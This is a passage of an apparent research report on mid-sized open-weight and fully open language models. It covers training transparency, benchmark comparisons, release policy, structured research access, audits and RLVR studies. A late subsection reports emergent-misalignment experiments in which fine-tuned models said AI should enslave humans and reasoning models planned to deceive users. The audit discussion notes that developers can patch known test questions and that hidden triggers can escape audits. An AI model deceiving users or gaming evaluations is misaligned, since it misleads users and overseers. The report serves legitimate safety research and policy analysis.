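Most of these comparisons needed only a base model and its descendant, and some open-weight developers publish both. Olmo's checkpoints also let researchers distinguish pretraining from mid-training, which is the most informative part of the result. The evidence is still observational. It comes from one training run per model series, and Olmo's mid-training introduced a lot of mathematics and code along with the traces. The obvious next experiment is to repeat mid-training without the traces, which anyone with enough computing power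 can do because Ai2 published the data.

### A base model chosen for its documentation

In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) at the software company ServiceNow wanted to study RLVR on several kinds of task at once. They needed a starting model whose earlier training they understood, so that they could attribute any change to their own training. They rejected Qwen3 because Alibaba describes its training data only in general terms, and ServiceNow's own Apriel-1.6 because it had already gone through reinforcement learning. They chose the older Apriel-1.5, a 15-billion-parameter model with a documented training recipe and no previous reinforcement learning or preference tuning.

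The training mix was 40% mathematics, 25% code, 15% logic puzzles, 10% instruction following and 10% function calling, all from public datasets. The reward included a penalty for answers that came close to the length limit. This penalty was smaller for correct answers to problems that few attempts had solved, which gave the model more room for long answers to hard questions. Training the chosen checkpoint took about 36 hours on 64 H100s, or about 2,300 GPU-hours.

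On the 2025 AIME, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.3% while the average answer shrank from 16,600 tokens to 11,300. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 70.8% with half the tokens. Scores on two tests of broader knowledge rose by about one point. The AIME has only 30 problems and scores varied by several points between runs, so the programming result is more convincing.

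This is better evidence for documentation than for full openness. ServiceNow built Apriel-1.5 on Pixtral-12B, an open-weight model from Mistral, which has not published its pretraining data. Pardinas and colleagues also withheld the final weights, and base their claim of reproducibility on public data, public code and a full description of the recipe. A good description of each training stage would give researchers part of what they want at little legal risk to the developer, but it wouldn't let them search the data for test questions or trace an answer to its source.

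### How far fully open models trail

The most common objection is that fully open models are weaker. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 are good models to compare because both have a dense 32-billion-parameter version. Ai2's best model at that size is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from December 2025. Ai2 made it by continuing the reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B |
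|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |

Ai2 ran these tests itself. Olmo scored higher on seven of the 16 tests in its comparison, and Qwen on nine. Qwen was trained on six times as much text as Olmo, which implies roughly 35 trillion tokens. This may partly explain why Olmo scored ten points lower on GPQA.

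However, Olmo was catching up with a model from April 2025. Qwen3-VL 32B, a newer model of the same size that also handles images, beat Olmo on 11 of the 16 tests, and Alibaba has released several generations since. Xu and colleagues, who have an interest in presenting fully open models favorably, acknowledged in 2026 that these still trail open-weight ones. But the 8B version of Apertus 1.5 followed instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones, and turning on its new thinking mode raised its mathematics scores by up to 20 points.

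Someone who wants to run their own post-training needs to compare base models instead. Alibaba never released the 32B base model of Qwen3, probably for competitive reasons, according to Lambert, so the alternative in that family was Qwen2.5 from 2024. In Ai2's tests, Olmo 3 32B came close to Qwen2.5 32B in mathematics (61.9 against 64.7) but trailed it in code (39.7 against 48.3). It scored well above Marin 32B on both. An updated K2-V2 had the highest mathematics score of all the models, including the open-weight ones, at 72.9, but it is more than twice Olmo's size.

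### Legal exposure and the cost of rerunning

Publishing training data shows copyright holders what a developer copied, and distributing the text may itself infringe their rights. The Apertus team therefore chose its data with publication in mind, using only openly available data and excluding material with restrictive licenses. If a website's owner asks not to be crawled, the team also removes pages collected before the request.

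These rules reduce the supply of training text, but it's hard to tell how much they weaken the model. The first 70B Apertus base model scored far below Olmo 3 32B in mathematics, 39.7 against 61.9, but its training was also spread over more than 1,000 languages. The Apertus approach also doesn't help a developer that has already trained on text it has no right to redistribute.

Another objection is that almost nobody can afford to use the data, because pretraining costs so much. But researchers rarely need to repeat the whole run. Kou and colleagues only had to run Olmo's published checkpoints, and others can start from a checkpoint and redo a single stage. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report for the 7B model, 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU, mid-training would take

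$$\frac{100 \times 10^9}{7{,}700 \times 3{,}600} \approx 3{,}600 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

That is 19 days on a server with eight H100s, or about $7,200 at $2 per GPU-hour. Ai2 also published a 10-billion-token sample of the mid-training data, which the same server could process in two days. A university group could therefore test whether the model learned to write "wait" from the thinking traces. Groups with smaller budgets could use Olmicro, a set of five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents the set as a way to study training with modest resources. Findings at that size may not carry over to a 32B reasoning model.

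A more serious weakness is that so few organizations make these models. GeekWire reported that at least ten former Ai2 staff have moved to Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Eight of the people it named are on the Olmo 3 author list. Lambert has also left, and wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he never got another big post-training project going after Olmo 3. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, has returned to lead Olmo research, and told Ai2 that the plans include large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning. Ai2 began a series of releases on 30 November 2026 with Olmicro, whose largest model is less than a tenth the size of Olmo 3 32B.

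## The case for testing first and for controlled access

In a statement published by Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei explained on 27 July 2026 why the company had not signed the open letter. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and they help businesses, developers and researchers. He saw no security benefit in banning American companies from using Chinese models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, he wanted mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

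The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological attacks and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. Amodei considered open weights potentially riskier than closed ones because of the loss of control that the letter's signatories had conceded. He left the tests to determine how much riskier, and allowed that better training methods might reduce the added risk. He disagreed with the signatories about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worried that a sufficiently capable model could help turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years.

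Amodei didn't explain what should happen to a model that failed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, had already suggested an answer. It would keep open release for most systems and leave existing models alone. A model that crossed a risk threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to vetted researchers, and a model too dangerous even for that would stay closed.

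Özcan and colleagues wanted common thresholds because developers currently set their own. One company's caution achieves little if another publishes a model with the same abilities. In 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, meanwhile, published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, though Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks don't measure the risks that concerned Anthropic.

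Most mid-sized models would probably fall into the open tier today, since they are a year or more behind the frontier. Whether they stay there depends on how regulators set the threshold. If it is a fixed level of capability, mid-sized models will eventually reach it. If regulators test only models close to the current frontier, a mid-sized model may go untested even when it has capabilities that caused alarm two years earlier. A fixed level makes more sense, because help with a biological weapon is no less dangerous once newer models can give better help. Regulators could still raise the level as defences improve.

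### A release cannot be undone

Much of the case for testing first and controlling access rests on the fact that nobody can withdraw published weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that a company that finds a flaw in a hosted model can correct it for every user at once, or switch the model off. After publishing the weights, the company can only offer a corrected version and hope that people adopt it.

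The letter's signatories compared open models with open-source software, where outside scrutiny helps get flaws fixed. The comparison is weak on this point. Software users have a reason to install a security patch because the flaw could hurt them, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, and anyone who wants that ability will keep the old version.

Licences offer little protection either. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers built a military model on Meta's Llama, although its licence prohibited such use.

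### When waiting pays

A mistake in judging a model before release is therefore permanent, but it doesn't follow that developers should always wait. Suppose that publishing a safe model brings a benefit *B*, that publishing a dangerous one brings a net loss *L*, and that the developer puts the probability of danger at *p*. Publishing now has an expected value of

$$(1-p)B - pL$$

The developer could instead test the model and publish only if it passes. Waiting costs *c* in research that people would otherwise have done in the meantime. If the tests catch a dangerous model with probability *d* and always pass a safe one, the expected value is

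$$(1-p)(B-c) - p(1-d)L$$

Waiting is better when the second value exceeds the first, which simplifies to

$$p\,d\,L > (1-p)\,c$$

If publishing a safe model brings a benefit of 100, publishing a dangerous one causes a loss of 1,000, and the chance of danger is 2%, publishing now has an expected value of 78. Waiting for perfect tests raises that to 88.2, assuming the delay reduces the benefit from 100 to 90. If the tests catch only half of dangerous models, the value of waiting is 78.2, barely more than that of publishing now. If they catch none, the developer has only delayed publication, and the value falls to 68.2. If the tests also blocked one safe model in twenty, they would have to catch 71% of dangerous ones for waiting to be better than publishing now.

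Irreversibility matters because it makes the loss, *L*, large. If the developer could switch off a dangerous model and so limit the loss to 100, waiting would save at most 2 and lose 9.8. A developer can switch off a model offered through an API, which is a good reason to offer it that way first and publish the weights later.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Anyone can justify delaying almost any model by assuming a large enough *L*, so *L* should count only the loss that the release itself adds. That depends on how likely attackers are to get the same knowledge anyway, which Seger and colleagues discuss as "counterfactual possession". If a comparable model were already public, and that cut *L* to a tenth, waiting would again lose more than it saved. Mid-sized models are often in this position, since much larger and more capable open models tend to come out before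 them.

A delay also has to produce information. The one-week delay planned for Inkling 2 Small meets this condition, because outside testers were to use that week. A long delay with no tests under way is justified only if something else is improving in the meantime. For example, Seger and colleagues expect some models to become safe to publish later as society grows more resilient.

Developers can learn some things about a model only from wide use, because people keep finding new abilities for months after its launch. Seger and colleagues therefore recommend staged release, in which a developer offers progressively larger versions through an API and watches what people do with them. If the developer has to add many safeguards during this process, it should expect misuse of the published weights, because users could remove those safeguards. Seger and colleagues admit that staged release delays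 the benefits and lets competitors take customers. It also can't show what people would do by retraining the weights, so testers have to try such retraining themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Research without a copy of the weights

Some supporters of restriction argue that researchers can get much of the benefit of open weights without a release. In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane described a hosted model that ordinary customers might only send prompts to, while approved researchers could fine-tune it or study its activations. He also suggested a central hub, similar to Hugging Face, that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could do what.

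Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers to find out how much access different kinds of research require. For most current evaluations of a model's capabilities and safety, researchers needed only to send prompts and read the answers, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its answers, often required them to inspect and change the model's internals. Some researchers had dropped projects on the most capable models because they couldn't get suitable access. Bucknall and Trager recommended research APIs that offer output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions and families of related models.

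Parts of such a service already exist, the most familiar being hosted fine-tuning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure as an example. Bucknall and Trager treat changing the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and running one's own reinforcement learning as separate permissions from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The host may also restrict the data or the amount of training.

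Hosted fine-tuning would have covered only part of the s1 project. It could have handled the training, but making the model reason for longer required control over how it generated each token, which an API would have to offer separately.

The shared service described in *NNsight and NDIF* already provides remote access to activations, but it runs open models. Such access to closed models remains largely a proposal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes most current third-party evaluations as black-box, meaning that evaluators send prompts and see only the outputs.

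Companies also run access programmes for selected outsiders. During GPT-2's staged release in 2019, OpenAI gave partner institutions access to the model to study its biases and ways to detect its text. Current programmes are mostly for safety evaluation. Testers may get a version without trained refusals or see the model's full reasoning, but they seldom get much time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most, whereas the EU's code of practice calls for at least 20 business days in most cases.

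A developer can also let vetted researchers download the weights. Özcan and colleagues compare this to UK Biobank, where scientists apply to use sensitive health data. Researchers who have the weights can run almost any experiment, but one leaked copy has the same effect as a public release. Seger and colleagues suggest giving each copy a unique fingerprint, which might help identify who leaked the weights but wouldn't undo the leak.

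The table sets these schemes against the main research uses of weights.

| Use of the weights | Hosted fine-tuning | Remote access to activations | Vetted download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on new examples | Yes | Depends on the host | Yes |
| Change the training method | Rarely | Depends on the host | Yes |
| Read and edit activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calculate exact output probabilities | Depends on the host | Yes | Yes |
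| Compress the model or test it on other hardware | No | No | Yes |
| Keep an unchanging copy | No | No | Yes |
| Publish a modified version for others to build on | No | No | Normally not |

Controlled access could support more research than critics tend to assume. For example, Kou and colleagues could have counted how often the word "wait" appears in Olmo's answers through an API that offered each checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues include checkpoints among the things a developer can provide with black-box access.

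The greatest loss, shown in the last row of the table, is that researchers with controlled access can't openly publish the models they build, because each modified version stays on the host's machines or with the vetted group. Nvidia and the s1 team published the models they had built on Qwen2.5, so others could improve or check them. The restriction matters less for research that produces a measurement than for research that produces a new model.

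Deeper access also makes a model easier to copy. According to Charnock and colleagues, output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and activations and gradients (the adjustments that training would make) could help someone reconstruct part of its weights. The host needs staff and secure systems to prevent this. Providing these for a mid-sized model that has passed its tests would cost the developer more than publishing the weights, and researchers would have less access to the model.

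### Who controls the access

Whoever runs the servers can refuse or withdraw access. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 model offline temporarily. About six weeks later, The Next Web reported another case, which followed a breach at Hugging Face. American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, so the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 analysed it instead, reviewing more than 17,000 actions.

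Neither case involved a researcher programme, and a good one might have given vetted defenders a model that would help them. But the defenders would have needed approval before the breach, and no programme run by the developer could have overridden the government in June.

Who qualifies for controlled access also matters. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity defenders. A doctoral student with a new idea for RLVR belongs to none of these groups. *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between what laboratory staff and outsiders can use may grow, and argues that outside safety researchers should make equal access a priority.

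Researchers who depend on a developer's permission also lose some independence. A developer that hosts a fine-tuning service can see the training data and often the results, which is awkward when it competes in the same field or the research might embarrass it. Seger and colleagues expected companies to favour collaborators who suited their commercial interests. They also described "independence by permissions", in which academics carry out a study freely but the developer has already decided what they can study. They proposed that a body representing several interests decide on access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommended an independently mediated programme, along with stable model versions and a safe harbour to protect good-faith researchers from retaliation.

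Critics of controlled access often cite *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper's main objection to black-box audits is that a language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test more than a tiny fraction. The results therefore depend heavily on which questions the auditors choose, and auditors can easily miss rare failures or hidden triggers. They also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter. A developer that knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

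*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. Black-box tests show how the system behaves in practice and carry less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since an audit can need more than the minimum.

Casper and colleagues' paper supports much deeper controlled access than companies usually offer, but it is a poor argument for publishing weights. They describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process on a model through an interface but can't copy its parameters. By their analysis, this would allow fine-tuning, interpretability work and every attack they list that uses a model's internals. Auditors would still need to see the data and documentation separately. Open models have still been important to auditing, because academics historically did most of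 their evaluation work with them.

### Masnick's charge

Masnick wrote in Techdirt (2026) that Amodei opposed a ban on open models while asking for a ban on everything that made them good. Besides testing, Amodei wanted tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Masnick accepted that the chip controls weren't aimed at open models as a business, and mainly objected to the crackdown. He argued that if tests can detect dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, restricting distillation adds nothing to safety and only protects American companies from cheaper rivals.

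According to Anthropic's statement, Amodei wanted to restrict distillation mainly to stop an authoritarian government from overtaking the United States in AI. Such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army, so testing models before public release wouldn't prevent that. Masnick may doubt that the danger is real, but he was wrong to judge the restriction only as a substitute for testing.

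He was right about its effect on open models. Amodei himself wrote that distillation lets China build much better models than its chips would otherwise allow, and that many of the companies involved publish their weights. In June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against it so far. Alibaba makes Qwen, the model family that academic research on mid-sized models depends on most. If the crackdown worked, future Qwen models might well be worse.

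If industrial-scale distillation from closed models were restricted, developers could still build good open models with reinforcement learning or by distilling from other open models, as Nvidia did with R1. But Amodei didn't define "industrial-scale", and even the academic s1 project relied on solutions from Gemini, a closed model. The project collected few solutions by industry standards, but academics would want a clear limit before doing the same.

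Masnick also feared that mandatory testing would turn into paperwork that only the largest companies could afford. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) names David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among the critics who have warned of regulatory capture. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies.

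Masnick didn't mention that Amodei had praised industry proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, including those from startups and academia. Such an exemption would cover most university projects but would be less help to a smaller company whose models were approaching the threshold. Amodei didn't say where the threshold should be, and governments shouldn't let Anthropic set it, because the company sells access to closed models and, by Masnick's account, had never released an open one.

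## What research has been built on these models

Much of what researchers know about training mid-sized reasoning models comes from experiments on weights that Alibaba published. Its competitors have also used these weights. In early 2025, DeepSeek used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B for an experiment that many developers have since copied.

### Imitation against trial and error

DeepSeek tested whether a mid-sized model could learn to reason well through reinforcement learning alone, or would do better by imitating the much larger R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It made two models from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, and the other on 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1, without reinforcement learning.

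| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model did better on every test. The comparison slightly favors distillation because it leaves out the compute used to train R1, but anyone can download R1 for free and benefit from that training. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is effective and takes little compute, but that going beyond existing models may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

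DeepSeek also reported that reinforcement learning had failed on two smaller models, a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive without getting better at the AIME. Only the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and two larger models improved substantially. Size wasn't the only factor, since Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after similar training, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. But for general-purpose models of that generation, DeepSeek's results are a good argument for releasing something larger than 7 billion parameters.

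Others soon repeated the distillation. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 open projects that copied or extended it, including s1. DeepSeek deliberately left it to other researchers to apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models, and Nvidia started its own long-running experiment from the smallest of these models. If Alibaba had kept Qwen2.5 closed, DeepSeek could have made a similar comparison on a model of its own. Nvidia would have found it harder to continue DeepSeek's work if DeepSeek had kept its models closed as well.

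### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

RLVR raises test scores, but researchers disagree about why. It may teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. If it only improves reliability, no amount of RLVR would take a model beyond what it learned in pretraining.

Most of the evidence comes from a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Researchers don't know *p*, so they collect *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

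$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The score on a test is the average pass@*k* over its problems.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@*k*. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them in 5% of attempts. Reinforcement learning raises the rate to 80% on one problem and cuts it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%. But with 100 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only one, so pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

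Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning and published. In nearly every comparison, the trained versions did better on single attempts, but the base models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts on Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model eventually solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

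A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution contained valid reasoning. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests.

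Their paper also helps explain DeepSeek's result. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model performed well above its base model no matter how many attempts both had, so imitating a stronger model did add something the base model lacked. This work required the weights of models from before and after training, as well as exact token probabilities, which showed that the base model was already quite likely to write the trained model's solutions.

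### Nvidia's reply

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their results, and Nvidia had reason to think it would. Its method, Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), starts from DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related Nvidia report, describes about 16,000 GPU-hours of training on 136,000 tasks, including mathematics, code, logic puzzles and science questions.

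Long training runs tend to stall because the model settles on a narrow range of answers, while the algorithm needs variety to learn from. To counter this, Nvidia added a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. As the model improved, the penalty began to hold it back, so Nvidia periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy and restarted the optimizer. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

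These are single-attempt scores, so they don't answer the objection. Nvidia did claim that ProRL let the model solve problems it couldn't solve at all before, though its *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* acknowledges that progress stalled after thousands of steps and sometimes reversed.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which had three authors from Nvidia, was the most careful check. It compared models question by question, with at least 4,096 attempts at each mathematics problem. Across 3,404 questions in all, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never did, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved.

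The gains depended on the task and the number of attempts. On a graph-colouring puzzle, the first version of the ProRL model was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every instance when given 2,048 attempts. On a harder version of the puzzle, the ProRL model did better at every number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. In counting animals' legs, it scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

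Losses were much smaller in larger models. Of two models with 14 billion parameters, Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model gained 16 questions and lost 23, and one of Nvidia's gained 8 and lost 23. At the bottom of the mid-sized range, reinforcement learning took away little of what the models could solve and added very little to it.

### What the 2026 studies changed

Newer work mostly examines why pass@*k* falls, rather than whether it does. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the fall to the choice of training problems. In RLVR, the model typically makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one is correct, the model's success rate is probably near 1 in 8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on the problem can't improve pass@256, but it still makes the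 model's answers more alike.

This slightly overstates the case. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has an 8% chance of producing a correct answer in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room to improve. But the experiments support the general point. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct attempt, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. (The training software has to penalize wrong answers directly for this to work, since eight failures scored against one another cancel out.)

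They also found that ordinary RLVR made some previously unsolved problems solvable early in training, though the model lost more problems than it gained. A fall in the number of solvable problems therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance, because a problem that the model solves once in 500 attempts on average has only a 40% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts.

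*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that reliability and ability are separate. Long problems need many correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete a 40-step solution about once in 7,500 attempts, so even a test that allows many attempts will usually record the problem as unsolvable. At 95% per step, the model succeeds about once in eight attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

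The same reasoning weakens the formal argument that RLVR can't go beyond the base model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that called the debate unresolved, cites a proof that no algorithm of this type makes progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But as Wu and colleagues explain, a language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero. In practice, the limit depends on which answers turn up often enough for training to reward them.

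Training on a few solutions from a stronger source seems to move that limit. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers to each problem to find those at or just beyond the edge of a model's ability. They picked 20 such problems, had a teacher model write structured solutions, fine-tuned the model on them and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this for three rounds. Averaged over five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models', while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

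The title overstates the role of reinforcement learning, since the new ideas came at least partly from the teacher. The result fits what DeepSeek and Yue and colleagues found about distillation, and it shows that a few dozen examples can be enough. The evidence so far suggests that plain RLVR mainly makes models more reliable, while adding a little ability and losing some that better methods could preserve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes one such method and claims only that it prevents losses.

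Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, below the range that this report calls mid-sized. Small models take less compute to train repeatedly, and Wu and colleagues needed more than six million sampled answers from each model for mathematics alone. The 32-billion-parameter releases were useful here mainly for checking that the pattern wasn't limited to small models.

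### Inside the reasoning

With the weights, researchers can also look for changes inside the model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changes how a model distributes probability over its final outputs but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. This is consistent with the view that RLVR makes better use of abilities the model already has, although arithmetic is a narrow test of that view.

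In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked which sentences in a chain of thought affect the answer. They worked mainly with DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each sentence in a solution, they had the model continue many times from the point just before it. They counted the sentence as important if the final answers changed a lot depending on whether the model wrote a similar sentence or a different one in its place.

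Surprisingly, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than most of the calculations, even though calculations take up much of a typical solution. The model would often have reached the same calculation another way, but a different plan led it to a different result.

The team then looked at attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens a model draws on. Some heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences, often the same ones that the resampling had identified. Blocking attention to a sentence showed which later sentences depended on it. These attention experiments required access to the model's internals. The resampling could be done through an API if it showed the full reasoning and let users restart it partway through, but closed developers seldom allow this.

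### A misalignment result that moved to open models

The best-known safety finding in this area began with a closed model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

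The intention behind the examples seems to matter. When the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, the model stayed well behaved even though the code was the same. The team repeated the experiment on several open models. The effect was clearest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's programming model, but weaker than in GPT-4o.

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which didn't let them see what had changed inside the model. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, therefore built smaller and cleaner examples from open models. The fine-tuned Qwen coder had given coherent answers only 67% of the time, which made it hard to tell misalignment from general damage. Their versions were coherent 99% of the time and misaligned in up to 40% of answers,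 and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They even produced it by training a single rank-1 adapter, an addition to the weights that can only push the model's activations along one direction.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found part of the cause of emergent misalignment. They misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with nine adapters, then computed a direction from the difference between its activations during misaligned and aligned answers. Removing that direction largely suppressed the bad behaviour, including in other copies of the model trained differently on different data. Six of the nine adapters contributed to misalignment in general, and two to bad answers on the subject of the training data.

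This is probably the clearest case of open weights advancing safety research, because each step after the discovery required researchers to edit the model. None of the models so far was a reasoning model, but *Thought Crime* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in reasoning models such as Qwen3-32B. Some of them wrote out plans to deceive the user before answering, while others justified harmful advice with reasoning that sounded harmless.

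### Teachers and starting points

Researchers have also used mid-sized models to train smaller ones. In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to train a smaller model for research that takes many steps of searching and reading. To avoid paying for live web searches, whose results also change from day to day, they built an offline collection of 15 million web pages. They made sure it contained documents from which the model could work out the answer to each of about 6,000 questions.

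The teacher could search the collection, open a page or find a phrase on it, but it didn't see the reference answers. After light filtering, more than 97,000 records of its searches and reasoning remained, some with over 100 tool calls. Li and colleagues kept the roughly 55,000 that ended in a correct answer and used them to fine-tune the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters.

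The training took about eight hours on eight H100s, or about $130 at $2 per GPU-hour, not counting the cost of running the teacher. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches over a fixed set of documents, the new model scored 54.8%, compared with 20.8% for Nemotron 3 Nano and about 36% for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. On the original BrowseComp, searching the live web, the new model scored 26.3%, slightly below OpenAI's o4-mini.

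Yan and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, also used the American model gpt-oss-120b as a teacher, in their case for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to each solution and favoured solutions that were likely under the teacher but unlikely under the student. After training on 448,000 examples, the student scored 83.3% on the 2025 AIME. A capable teacher under the Apache licence is valuable for this work because developers of closed models usually hide the full reasoning and forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs.

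In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) give a recipe for mid-training models that write software. They trained the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 500 billion tokens, mostly code changes with the discussions around them and whole software repositories. Records of AI agents at work made up 10% of the data, and text from the original pretraining made up 20%, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned.

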